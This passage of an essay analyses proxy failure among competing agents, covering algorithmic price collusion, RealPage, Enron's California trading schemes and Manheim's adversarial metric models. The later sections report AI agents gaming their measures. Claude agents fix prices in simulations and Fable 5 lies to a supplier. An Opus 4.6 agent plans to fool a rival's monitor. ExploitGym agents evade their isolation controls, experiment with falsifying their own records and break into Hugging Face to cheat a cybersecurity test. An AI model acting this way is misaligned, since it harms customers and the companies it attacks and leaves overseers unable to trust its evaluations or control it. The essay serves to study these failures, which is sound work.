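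Clark and Ershov, who worked on the study, summarise the results of the version accepted for publication. Adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average, but the increase came only from stations with local competitors. If the software had merely forecast demand better or charged more at busy times, stations without competitors should have gained too.

The comparison of markets with two or three stations is more informative. Margins didn't rise where only some of the stations adopted pricing algorithms, but where all of them did, margins were almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. The margin is only a small part of the price of petrol. If a station made 8 cents on a litre, 40% more would add about 3 cents.

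After all the stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms, they became more likely to match a competitor's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow an increase. Clark and Ershov call this somewhat analogous to punishment, or to price matching. Fast matching can discourage cuts even if it isn't meant as punishment, because a station that cuts its price keeps its advantage only briefly. But a station that matches every cut may just be competing hard, so the margins are better evidence of weaker competition than the matching is.

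Of the evidence on pricing programs, this study comes closest to passing the five tests. The stations were real businesses that presumably used the programs to raise profits. The authority relies on separate decisions as a sign of competition. That proxy failed, and the rise in margins measures how far it diverged from the goal. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any fuel brand or software company behaved anticompetitively, so a search for communication would probably have found nothing. Markets where only one of two stations adopted a program provide something close to a single-agent baseline, which is rare for deployed systems.

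The weakest part of the evidence is the inference about which stations adopted the software. Two of the four signs of adoption, frequent price changes and quick responses, depend partly on what competitors do. A station that still set its prices by hand might have shown both after its only rival installed the software, and Assad and colleagues could then have counted it as an adopter. This mistake would be most common in the markets where every station seemed to have adopted.

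It is also unknown whether neighbouring stations used the same supplier's software. If they used different programs, the higher margins probably resulted from interaction between separate agents, as in the simulation. If they used the same one, the supplier might have combined their data or given them all the same strategy. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities settle the question with a census of pricing software.

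### Language models as sellers

Language models weaken the objection about slow learning, because their training gives them information about prices and competition before their first sale. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in simulated markets with a few sellers. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being instructed to collude. Seemingly harmless differences in the instructions greatly affected how high prices went. The researchers attributed the high prices partly to the models' tendency to avoid starting a price war.

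This sensitivity to wording makes intent to collude harder to identify. A manager who asks a pricing algorithm for steady long-term profits might unknowingly raise prices across a market, and nothing in the instruction would look like an offer to a rival.

Sellers can also stop competing without matching prices. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing such markets, describes earlier work in which language-model firms with a lasting memory chose how much of each of several products to supply. The firms divided the products among themselves without communicating directly. An authority that looked only for identical prices could miss this, because each firm would appear to be a specialist.

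Anthropic's 2026 study of groups of Claude agents included a pricing game. Three to eight agents sold goods they had all bought at the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One agent opened by pointing out that they all paid 10, "so a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

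Eight sellers should find it harder than two to keep prices high. In the textbook version of this game, all the customers go to the cheapest seller. If *n* sellers share the market at a high price, one that slightly undercuts the rest multiplies its profit by almost *n* for one period. If the others then start a permanent price war, it earns nothing afterwards. Keeping to the high price pays only if each period's profit counts for at least 1 − 1/*n* as much as the previous period's. This threshold is 50% for two sellers, about 67% for three, and 87.5% for eight. A private channel doesn't change this calculation, but it makes a common price easy to find.

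The agents had more trouble hiding an agreement than reaching one, because an authority looks for explicit messages. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list of offers, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. This result matters more for the authority's proxy, because there were no direct messages to find.

Matching prices alone don't establish collusion, because competition in the textbook game also leads to identical prices, just above the wholesale cost of 10. Collusion differs from competition in how far prices are above 10, and Anthropic doesn't report this for the agents without a communication channel. It also doesn't say how many times it ran the game or whether the agents punished price cuts. Similar agents also don't always cooperate. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment, the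 agents could communicate but all betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

### Cartels among vending machines

Vending-Bench, a test by the San Francisco company Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending-machine business. The model negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, and Andon Labs ranks it by its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can send each other emails, goods and money.

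Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices in the Arena. Anderson writes that Anthropic attributed this and other misconduct, such as lying and refusing refunds, to business-specific training and training meant to help the model resist hostile agents. Anthropic left out both when it trained Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

Price collusion returned in a later model, Claude Fable 5. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it was the only model to propose collusion in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so it could dictate the competitor's prices.

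The models behaved differently even though they all had the same target, a high bank balance, which gave Opus 4.8 as much reason to collude as the others. Asking a capable model to make money therefore doesn't automatically lead to cartels, and training seems to have a large influence. However, the comparison isn't a clean experiment, because successive models differ in more than those two kinds of training.

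OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed in a round of a simulated vending competition on 24 July 2026. They knew that their rivals were AI agents, but pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The Japanese site TechFeed gives the final balances as about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. The model that broke the agreement finished first, as the calculation for the textbook game would predict if the others failed to punish it, but one round can't establish that it won because of the undercutting.

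Some coverage made collusion look more profitable than it was. Vending Times and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) both presented Opus 5's average balance of $11,182 as the result of competition between the machines. TechFeed explains that the figure comes from five runs of the solo test, which had no rival to collude with. In the Arena, Opus 5 earned less and came second.

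The Arena offers some evidence that sellers don't need to share a model to attempt collusion. But these agents could discuss prices by email, so the contest doesn't show whether different models would coordinate without communicating. It is also only a simulation, as TechRepublic cautions, so like Anthropic's pricing game and the Q-learning simulation, it doesn't show collusion in real use. The Arena and the pricing game are still useful for studying interaction, because a seller can't fix prices without at least one other seller. Lying, however, doesn't require a competing seller. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price, purely as a negotiating tactic.

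### RealPage and the shared adviser

Many American landlords use the same pricing software, made by RealPage. Clark and Ershov counted more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage in 2022 and 2023, in which plaintiffs claimed that the software let landlords coordinate on higher rents. In a similar suit, plaintiffs accused Las Vegas hotel operators of using a program called Rainmaker to coordinate on higher room prices.

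Lawyers call this arrangement hub-and-spoke collusion. The adviser is the hub, and the firms that use it are the spokes. If the adviser collects private data from all of them, it can base its recommendation to one landlord on what the others charge and how many of their flats are empty, even if the landlords never contact each other.

This differs from two programs that learn to avoid a price war. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, an adviser that set both firms' prices could choose 1.92 immediately, without learning punishments, because it would have no rival. The failure would then come from one optimiser controlling several sellers, so the case would not meet the requirement of at least two optimisers. RealPage had less control than that, since landlords could reject its recommendations. But the more closely they followed them, the more the market would resemble one with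 a single seller.

Authorities can also deal with the shared adviser more easily, because they can point to a company, a contract and a pool of data. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. The settlement would bar the software from using competitors' non-public data to set current rents, and would let RealPage train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old. But a few months before that proposal, a federal appeals court had upheld the dismissal of the hotel case. The court did not accept that competing hotels restrained trade just by licensing the same software.

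State legislatures have gone further. In October 2025, New York enacted a law against software that coordinates rents between landlords. California changed its competition law for all kinds of business the same year, despite opposition from the California Chamber of Commerce and other groups that considered the change too broad. According to a Los Angeles Times story reposted by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, the change makes clear that firms that never communicate directly may still be fixing prices if their pricing software leads them to charge a common rate. The story was about a lawsuit over AI pricing of petrol, so American courts may soon have to consider a market much like the German one.

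Under these rules, an authority can look for shared software or pooled data as well as communication between competitors, but these are all proxies. The rules would catch an adviser like the one the plaintiffs describe, but would do much less about two stations that buy programs from different suppliers and use only public prices. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own doesn't break competition law in most jurisdictions, even if prices rise as a result.

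For such cases, Calvano and colleagues suggest testing the pricing programs. An authority can demand a copy of a program, put it in a simulated market and cut a rival's price to see how the program responds, whereas it can't rerun a manager's decisions. Clark and Ershov add that regulators could run such tests before a firm uses a program, and flag any that responds to price cuts in a way that keeps prices high.

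It is hard to decide which responses to forbid. A ban on matching a competitor's price cut would outlaw one of the most common forms of competition. A regulator might instead use a narrower test, looking for programs that undercut the rival's new price and then return to the old price, as the Q-learning programs did after small cuts. But developers who knew the test could train programs to pass it, for instance by delaying the punishment until after the period that the regulator simulates.

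## Exploiting, deceiving or overwriting another agent's measure

A developer who trains a pricing program to pass a regulator's test only needs to know where the test gives the wrong answer, without having to lie to the regulator or tamper with its software. This is adversarial optimisation. It gives the opponent the least control among Manheim's three classes that involve an opponent and a victim. Input spoofing and filtering adds control over the victim's evidence, and goal co-option adds control over the systems the victim depends on.

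An opponent with little control usually needs more knowledge. To pick the cases where a measure errs, it has to understand the measure better than the victim does. An intruder who can edit the victim's scoring rule may only need to break into the system. Manheim therefore describes insecure computers as a tempting weak point that may take much less effort to attack.

### Steering a victim towards its own mistakes

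In Manheim's simplest adversarial model, the victim wants options with a high true value but sees only a noisy measurement of each, and some measurements are noisier than others. The opponent wants the victim to end up with a low true value. It knows which options have the noisier measurements and steers the victim towards them.

Suppose the victim takes the highest-scoring of ten options, where each score is the option's true value plus noise, and the true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the noise also has a standard deviation of 1, the winning option scores about 2.2 on average and is worth about 1.1. If the opponent arranges for the noise on all ten options to have a standard deviation of 3, the winner scores about 4.9 but is worth only about 0.5.

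This is the regressional error that any inexact metric produces, except that another agent sets the amount of noise. A victim that knew the noise level could discount its scores accordingly. Manheim's other examples also depend on one side knowing more, as when a chess program learns which openings a particular rival plays worst, or an attacker copies a victim's model to find inputs that fool it.

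### A filter that pays off only when the victim selects

Manheim's second model, optimisation theft, adapts one from his earlier paper with Garrabrant. The victim's metric is *M*<sub>V</sub> = *G*<sub>V</sub> + *X*, where *G*<sub>V</sub> is the victim's goal and *X* is an irrelevant quirk of the measurement. After seeing this metric, the opponent chooses its own, *M*<sub>O</sub> = *G*<sub>O</sub> × *X*, where *G*<sub>O</sub> is the opponent's goal.

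For example, an employer hires by test score, which equals ability (*G*<sub>V</sub>) plus a knack for tests (*X*) that is useless in the job. An agency draws up the list of candidates and earns larger fees on some than on others (*G*<sub>O</sub> is the fee minus the average fee). The agency's metric is high for candidates with either a good knack and a high fee or a poor knack and a low fee.

Let *G*<sub>V</sub>, *X* and *G*<sub>O</sub> be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Across all candidates, the covariance between the agency's goal and its metric is

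E[*G*<sub>O</sub>² *X*] − E[*G*<sub>O</sub>] E[*G*<sub>O</sub> *X*] = E[*G*<sub>O</sub>²] E[*X*] = 0,

so ranking everyone by *M*<sub>O</sub> tells the agency nothing useful about fees. Manheim says that this correlation is zero for a normal *X* with any mean *μ*, as Manheim and Garrabrant had in the original version. In fact the covariance equals *μ* times the variance of *G*<sub>O</sub>, so it is zero only if *μ* is zero. With *μ* = 1, the correlation would already be 0.71 before anyone had selected anything. The slip is easy to repair, because the agency can multiply its fee by the difference between *X* and its average.

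The correlation changes once the employer considers only the top 5% of scores:

1. *M*<sub>V</sub> has variance 2, so the cut-off is 1.645 × √2, or about 2.33. The average score above it is about 2.92.
2. On average, half of any score is *X*. The mean of *X* among the selected candidates is therefore about 1.459.
3. For a given score, *X* varies around half that score with variance 0.5. The mean of *M*<sub>V</sub>² above the cut-off is about 8.79, so the mean of *X*² is 0.5 + 8.79/4, or about 2.70.
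4. The employer's selection doesn't affect fees, so *G*<sub>O</sub> still has mean 0 and variance 1. Its covariance with *M*<sub>O</sub> is now 1.459, and the variance of *M*<sub>O</sub> is 2.70.

The correlation is 1.459/√2.70, or about 0.89. It rises as the employer becomes choosier.

| Candidates the employer considers | Correlation between *G*<sub>O</sub> and *M*<sub>O</sub> |
|---|---|
| All | 0 |
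| Top 50% | 0.56 |
| Top 20% | 0.79 |
| Top 5% | 0.89 |
| Top 1% | 0.93 |

The agency can profit from this just by dropping every candidate whose *M*<sub>O</sub> is negative. Half of the remaining candidates still carry an above-average fee, so an auditor who counted them would find nothing odd. But 97.5% of the employer's top 5% have an above-average knack for tests, and on the filtered list they all carry an above-average fee too. Without the filter, half of the hires would carry an above-average fee.

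The employer loses nothing in this version. The filter removes half of the candidates at every level of ability and knack, so the average ability of the top 5% stays at 1.46. This isn't a failure by Manheim's definition, in which the failing agent harms its own outcome. It becomes a failure if the high-fee candidates are worse for the employer in some way that the test misses, or if the agency filters harder. Keeping only candidates with a very high *M*<sub>O</sub> leaves a list full of people with an extreme knack for tests, so the top scores reflect ability less.

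### Invented evidence and hidden evidence

The agency told no lies about anyone on its list, whereas an opponent that spoofs creates false evidence. Manheim makes the same distinction between two ways of tricking a trading program. In momentum ignition, the trades are genuine, and the victim misreads a real change in the market. Order spoofing, which is illegal, involves placing orders the trader plans to cancel, so the victim reacts to demand that never existed. If a program compares 1,000 buy orders with 1,000 sell orders, adding 4,000 false buy orders raises the buyers' share from 50% to 83%. Manheim presents spoofing by high-frequency traders as an allegation and gives no proven case.

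Some victims choose what to look at next, so an opponent can plant something that seems worth looking at. Manheim mentions decoy systems and crowds of fake identities. He also cites two commenters on Eisen's post about the $23 million book who suggested that shoppers could trick badly built pricing programs into giving discounts. If the seller bordeebook's program had applied its 27% markup to a false $20 listing, it would have offered the book for about $25.

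Filtering out true information can distort a measure as much as adding false information. Suppose a product has 100 reviews, 60 with five stars and 40 with one star, for an average of 3.4. If the seller discourages 30 of the unhappy customers from posting, the average becomes 4.43. The seller would need to add 180 false five-star reviews to get the same average. A website that checked whether each review came from a real customer would catch the invented reviews but not the missing ones. Manheim lists false and discouraged reviews as attacks on rating systems, but he doesn't measure how much either changes real ratings or sales.

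### Congestion that existed on paper

The best-documented case is Enron's trading in California, which Manheim mentions in one sentence. After the state restructured its electricity market in 1996, the California Power Exchange ran an auction for the next day's power. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) ran the grid and a real-time market for last-minute needs. Firms sent CAISO schedules of where they would put power onto the grid and where they would take it off. If the schedules would overload a line, CAISO paid firms that scheduled power in the opposite direction.

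Scheduled power was a proxy for actual power. CAISO's software modeled electricity as flowing along the declared routes, but CAISO's *Analysis of Trading and Scheduling Strategies Described in Enron Memos* (2002) acknowledges that the power often took other routes. In a scheme they called Death Star, Enron's traders exploited this by scheduling power against the congestion along a route that ended where it began, partly on lines that CAISO didn't control. Enron was paid for relieving congestion even though no power entered or left the grid.

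Staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US energy regulator, investigated the market. Their report, *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), describes Death Star and two similar schemes as designed to earn payments by "fooling" CAISO's congestion program. Earlier, in May 1999, Enron scheduled 2,900 megawatts over a line with 15 megawatts of available capacity.

CAISO found that Enron earned about $2.8 million between 1998 and 2001 from pairs of schedules that could have been circular, out of $14.4 million for all firms. Only about $484,000 of Enron's share came from the routes described in its Death Star memo. The true amounts could be lower, because some of the schedules may have represented real power, or higher, because the search would have missed loops split between several firms.

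Enron's false schedules did not always work. In a scheme called load shift, it overstated demand in southern California and understated it in the north, which made the line between them look busier. Enron had paid $3.6 million for rights to most of the congestion revenue on that line, and it received about $33 million in July and August 2000. However, FERC staff found that Enron had generally failed to move the congestion price, which two large utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) and Southern California Edison, often set through their own bidding.

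### Two sets of false schedules

The utilities also submitted false schedules. They understated their customers' demand to keep the next-day price down, then bought the rest in the real-time market, where a cap limited the price. For one hour on 26 August 2000, PG&E expected to need 9,060 megawatts but bought only 3,813 in advance. That left 58% of its demand to a real-time market designed to supply less than 5%.

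Enron did the reverse by scheduling power for customers who didn't exist, then delivering the power and collecting the real-time price. For much of 2000 it overstated its demand by 500 to 1,000 megawatts, roughly doubling the true figure. CAISO learned to ignore the schedules and forecast demand itself. It regarded Enron's overstatement as benign, because the extra power partly made up for the utilities' understatement.

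Schedules were meant to show the next day's demand, but stopped doing so as firms on both sides pursued lower costs or higher profits. FERC staff describe Enron's strategy as a response to the utilities' strategy, which was itself a response to how the two markets' rules interacted. Prices in May 2000 support this account. When the real-time price reached its $750 cap while next-day power cost $40 to $50, Enron and a Canadian trader scheduled an extra 1,000 to 2,000 megawatts. The next day the real-time price fell below the next-day price, and the strategy was temporarily unprofitable.

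This comes closer than Death Star to showing that a failure needed several agents. However, Enron overstated its demand again from August to November 2001, when CAISO says other firms were understating theirs relatively little. Either the strategy was still profitable for another reason or Enron's traders kept using it out of habit.

### What was illegal, and what it caused

FERC staff concluded that Enron's scheduling schemes broke anti-gaming rules in force since April 1998. Those rules also counted taking undue advantage of "facility outages" as gaming, so Enron's strategic timing of maintenance may not have been as clearly legal as Manheim suggests. However, the full commission had not adopted the staff report.

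The criminal cases provide firmer evidence. Thompson (2002), in *Belden Plea Press Conference*, announced a charge of conspiracy to commit wire fraud against Timothy Belden, who had run Enron's western power trading. It alleged that his group made power lines appear congested when they weren't, then took payment for relieving them. Belden forfeited $2.1 million. JURIST's *Ex-Enron executives sentenced to probation for electricity market manipulation* (2007) reports that he and another trader, Jeffrey Richter, each received two years' probation. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (2004) reports that a third, John Forney, admitted inventing Death Star and said that he and others had "fictitiously relieved congestion".

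These schemes do not account for all the damage from the Californian energy crisis. FERC (2020) puts monetary settlements over the crisis at $4.3 billion, but they covered far more than false schedules. FERC staff found no evidence that the practices in Enron's memos had contributed to the blackouts. According to FERC's *Findings at a Glance* (2003), a shortage of supply, flawed market design and inconsistent rules made significant manipulation possible, and manipulation would have failed in a sound market.

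### Fraud without a failed proxy, and the reverse

California's natural gas market had a lot of both dishonesty and proxy failure, so it helps to show the difference between them. Gas prices helped to determine what most wholesale buyers paid for electricity. Trade publications compiled gas price indices from deals that traders reported to them.

The summary of FERC's *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* calls false reporting "epidemic". Five major trading companies admitted that their employees had given false information to the two most influential publications. The employees had invented trades, exaggerated volumes, altered prices and left out real trades, so they both spoofed and filtered the evidence. Some did this to raise the value of their own holdings, and others to make the market look busier. Some traders believed the publications could spot invented trades, but FERC staff couldn't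 confirm this.

Reliant, an energy company, distorted the same measure with real trades. At Topock, a trading point on the California border, it bought and sold many times the gas it needed in rapid bursts. This pushed up the price, and Reliant's profits from selling near the top lowered the overall cost of the gas it kept. FERC staff estimated that this trading raised the price of gas by $8.54 per million British thermal units in December 2000 and by $1.69 over nine months. They also found that Reliant had not violated the terms of its certificate to sell gas, because the rules did not explicitly ban such trading.

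| Conduct | Was the information false? | What happened to the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Enron's Death Star | Yes | CAISO paid for relief without any power flowing |
| Enron's load shift | Yes | The congestion price generally didn't move |
| False demand schedules by Enron and the utilities | Yes | Schedules stopped indicating demand |
| False gas-price reports | Yes | The indices became unreliable, by an unknown amount |
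| Reliant's trading at Topock | No, the trades were real | The gas price rose well above its estimated level without them |

For a Goodhart effect, the important question is whether a measure that somebody relied on stopped tracking its goal because somebody was optimising. Load shift was dishonest, but the proxy kept tracking its goal. Reliant's trades were real, yet the price stopped reflecting what gas would have cost in a competitive market. An investigator who looked only for lies would have wrongly included load shift and missed Reliant. Similarly, a company that simply bills a customer for goods it never sent has committed fraud without causing a Goodhart effect.

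Reliant's case does well on the five tests. The market was in real use, Reliant was cutting its costs while other traders sought their own profits, and the Topock price stood for the competitive cost of gas. The estimated divergence is large, though it relies on FERC staff's reconstruction of the market without Reliant. For calculating refunds, the staff recommended using the price where producers sold the gas plus the cost of transporting it. That was about $5.60 lower on average, but the staff couldn't tell how much of the gap was due to genuine scarcity.

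The need for several agents is the weakest point. One company moved the price by itself, as the opponent in an adversarial case usually does. It could do so partly because others wrongly thought Topock was a liquid market, and because gas buyers could pass higher costs on in electricity prices. Manheim's adversarial classes meet this requirement almost by definition, since an attack requires an attacker. A better test is how well the measure would have worked if nobody had attacked it. CAISO's congestion software would not have worked very well even without an attack, because power often took a different route from the scheduled one.

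### Changing the objective itself

Manheim describes three versions of goal co-option, none of which requires the victim to misjudge anything. The opponent can rewrite the victim's reward function, intercept and change its output, or alter the data or labels it learns from. He cites an attack in which changing a limited number of training labels severely damaged a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Such changes may leave fewer traces than false data would, and a slight change to a reward function may have no obvious effect until the victim is in use. Even read-only access can help an opponent by revealing the metric it needs for the subtler attacks.

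An episode in California's electricity market comes close to this class of failure. According to FERC staff, a CAISO employee telephoned an Enron trader and suggested a bid of $91.86, which would set the price for reserve power at its ceiling. The trader submitted a bid at the maximum. The employee was trying to stop firms from selling reserves to CAISO a day ahead and buying them back cheaply later. Other firms relied on CAISO to run a neutral market, and its own employee had arranged the price. But the employee used an ordinary bid and did not change anyone's software or objective, and FERC staff thought the incident was isolated.

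The Claude agents that fought over a shared backend in Anthropic's laboratory had the access needed for co-option. Most of their sabotage stopped the victims from acting but didn't change what they were trying to do. However, one agent, an Opus 4.6 assigned to the Rust version, planned to deceive a rival. Its program's status message would identify it as the rival's TypeScript version, so that the rival's monitoring program would leave it alone. The rival used that message as a proxy for whether its own version was running, and under the plan the check would pass while the Rust version ran instead.

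If an intruder rewrites an agent's objective, the agent may still optimise the new one well. Calling this a Goodhart effect stretches the term, because optimisation didn't break the old relationship between proxy and goal; the intruder replaced it. Such a case is better understood as an ordinary computer security problem. The overlap between spoofing and exploitation in California is one reason to ask whether Manheim's three adversarial classes are really a single class.

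### One liar among four informants

Language models that act for people have to rely on what other parties tell them, and some of those parties will want to mislead them. Anthropic tested how well Claude models cope with an informant that lies.

In each episode, a Claude model made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a situation it couldn't observe. It relied on four scripted scouts, who each reported on part of the situation, with some overlap. One scout lied at a fixed rate, in ways that affected the decisions. Nobody warned the model that a source might be unreliable.

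Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. One averaged all the reports, and the other ignored the liar once its reports had contradicted those of two other scouts. If three honest scouts put the speed on a road at 40 and the liar says 80, the average is 50, and a driver will wrongly choose that road over one where traffic moves at 45. Excluding the liar corrects the mistake, but if only two scouts have seen the road and they disagree, the model can't tell from that disagreement alone which one is lying.

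As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell as low as 62%. In four scenarios, newer models generally recovered more of the gap between trusting everybody and knowing who was lying.

Because accuracy fell as the lying increased, the liar was probably responsible for the extra mistakes. But the scouts followed a script, so the test had only one optimiser. A fixed rate of lying is also fairly easy to detect. A scout with its own goal could build trust by telling the truth about trivial matters, then lie only when the stakes were high. The 85% may therefore overstate how well Mythos 5 would do against a real opponent.

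Anthropic points out that a model made generally more sceptical would do better against the liar but worse in a companion experiment, where the right choice depended on agents believing a colleague who alone held a decisive fact. People handle this partly through reputations and courts, which punish liars without requiring everyone to distrust everyone else. Anthropic notes that agents don't yet have an equivalent.

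### Hiding, mixing and randomising the measure

An opponent has to know a metric to exploit it, so an obvious defence is to keep the metric secret. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) discusses secrecy and several other defences, including using more metrics, choosing among them at random and settling some details only after everyone has acted.

The example of the employer and the agency lets us compare some of these. Suppose the employer has a second test that measures ability just as well but rewards an unrelated knack. As before, it hires the top 5% from the agency's filtered list.

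| Employer's method | What the agency filters on | Hires with above-average fees | Average ability of hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | First knack | 97.5% | 1.46 |
| Second test, kept secret | First knack | 50% | 1.46 |
| Either test, chosen at random | First knack | 74% | 1.46 |
| Either test, chosen at random | Both knacks combined | 88% | 1.46 |
| Average of both tests | Both knacks combined | 92% | 1.68 |

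Secrecy protects the employer completely here, as long as it lasts. Choosing a test at random helps much less once the agency knows which tests the employer might use. Averaging the tests protects only slightly against the agency, but it improves the hires' ability because the two knacks partly cancel out. An employer that mostly cares about ability should therefore average the tests, even though the agency still picks most of the winners.

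Each defence has drawbacks that the table leaves out. Manheim warns that a secret metric gradually stops being secret as people see who receives rewards and work out why. The staff who run the system may also leak it, especially if their own performance depends on the results. Secret metrics therefore work best when an organisation replaces them after one use, as schools do with exam questions. Secrecy also makes a system seem less fair, and people who understand neither the metric nor the goal don't know what to aim for.

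Adding metrics rewards things that nobody measured before. A school judged only on reading and arithmetic, for example, has no incentive to teach science. But somebody has to work out how people could game each new metric, and more tests are no help if pupils cheat on all of them in the same way. Weighting the metrics at random makes gaming less rewarding, but it also ties rewards less closely to the goal, and participants may resent it. Choosing the weights afterwards lets the organiser discard a measure that someone has gamed, but it delays feedback and gives the organiser discretion that they could use corruptly.

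The employer could also select less strictly. Hiring from the top half of the list instead of the top 5% would reduce the share with above-average fees from 97.5% to 75%, but average ability would fall from 1.46 to 0.56. In his 2019 paper, Manheim says that settling for a good enough result can stop an agent from over-optimising or exploiting others, but doesn't protect it from an agent that sets out to exploit it.

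California's regulators mostly tried to check the evidence. FERC staff recommended that publishers build gas indices only from data that authorities could audit, and that companies' risk offices supply the data instead of their traders. CAISO considered taking back congestion payments from firms whose actual supply or use of power didn't match their schedules. This would have replaced the schedules as a proxy with a measure much closer to the goal, though only after the event.

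CAISO could also ban a particular trick after discovering it. In one scheme, Enron scheduled exports to relieve congestion, collected the payment and then cancelled the exports. It earned $54,000 this way on three days in June and July 2000. CAISO prohibited the practice on 21 July, the day after the last of the three, and reported two years later that it had not happened since.

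## Agents that jointly gamed a test

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents spent days trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but they found one another, pooled their efforts and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for clues about the scoring. Unlike Enron's traders, who made money because they understood CAISO's congestion software, the agents had misunderstood how the test was scored.

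In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives software with a particular weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the aim was to measure whether a model could find and exploit the weakness itself, without getting the answer some other way. OpenAI uses such results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. The test score was therefore the proxy, and the goal was to learn what the models could do.

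### A cheat that would have worked

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. Both organizations study AI safety.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could see it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined what became a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to send over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700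 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents also got around the controls meant to isolate them, and some experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions.

Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary published under the same title, says that the agents took less than four hours to find a cheat that produced the correct flag for any task. But some of them had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag by cheating, because they expected the scorer to detect the cheating and fail it.

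OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An agent could have passed just by submitting the flag it already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the right flag, "for no improvement on evaluation score".

The score could have been badly wrong. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. A model that honestly solved all the others would score 78%, and the cheat would have raised that to 100%. It is unclear how far the scores actually moved, because Wijk and colleagues did not trace what the agents finally submitted, and many runs stopped abruptly on 12 July, probably before the agents could submit anything. The score could also have been too low, since an agent that failed its assigned task while helping to break into a company's live servers would count as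 a failure on a test of hacking ability.

### Looking for the scorer

The motive seemed simpler at first. Willison (2026) wrote on his blog on 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed its role, that the model had broken into Hugging Face to cheat by stealing the answers. OpenAI's technical report in August still described the agents as trying to find or steal solutions.

Wijk and colleagues looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

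| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or earlier attempts. These motives overlap, because a record of someone else's attempt might also show how the scorer had treated it. An AI model sorted the agents by motive, and the researchers had no time to check its work closely, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the figure of 60 would have to be far off before stealing answers became the better explanation, and many agents already believed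 that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal.

The agents were optimising for what they believed the metric was, which differed from the metric OpenAI used. This is unusual among proxy failures. If they had understood the scorer correctly, they would have had less reason to attack anyone, but more of them would probably have submitted false passes.

### Agents that ended their own runs

An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so no agent could watch its own work being scored. A group could get around this by having one agent submit early and arrange for the others to learn something about what happened next. Other experiments risked breaking the software an agent needed for its own task. Agents with little time left often volunteered, and a few agents that coordinated the work sent recruiters to find more volunteers.

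Some of the recruited agents needed persuading. One had a very large budget left and wondered whether it should give up its own chance for the team's benefit. After others urged it to, it decided that the sacrifice was rational because its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed these experiments dropped its own minutes before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed what the others could learn.

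The mistaken belief about the scorer made such sacrifices seem small. Suppose a poisoned agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and expects an experiment to raise the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each. It would give up 0.02 expected passes to gain one for the others. In fact, the agent could have passed by submitting its flag, so it would be giving up a whole pass. Any of the others that knew the cheat could have passed the same way, so they didn't need the experiment.

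OpenAI's scoring also gave the agents little reason to compete. One agent's pass on ExploitGym took nothing away from another's, whereas laboratories seeking a fixed number of grants lose when a rival does well. This helps explain why the agents shared methods freely, and why Wijk and colleagues saw none that just used the others' work without contributing. It doesn't explain why some would give up their own chance of passing, which agents often described in their reasoning as helping their "peers" or the "collective".

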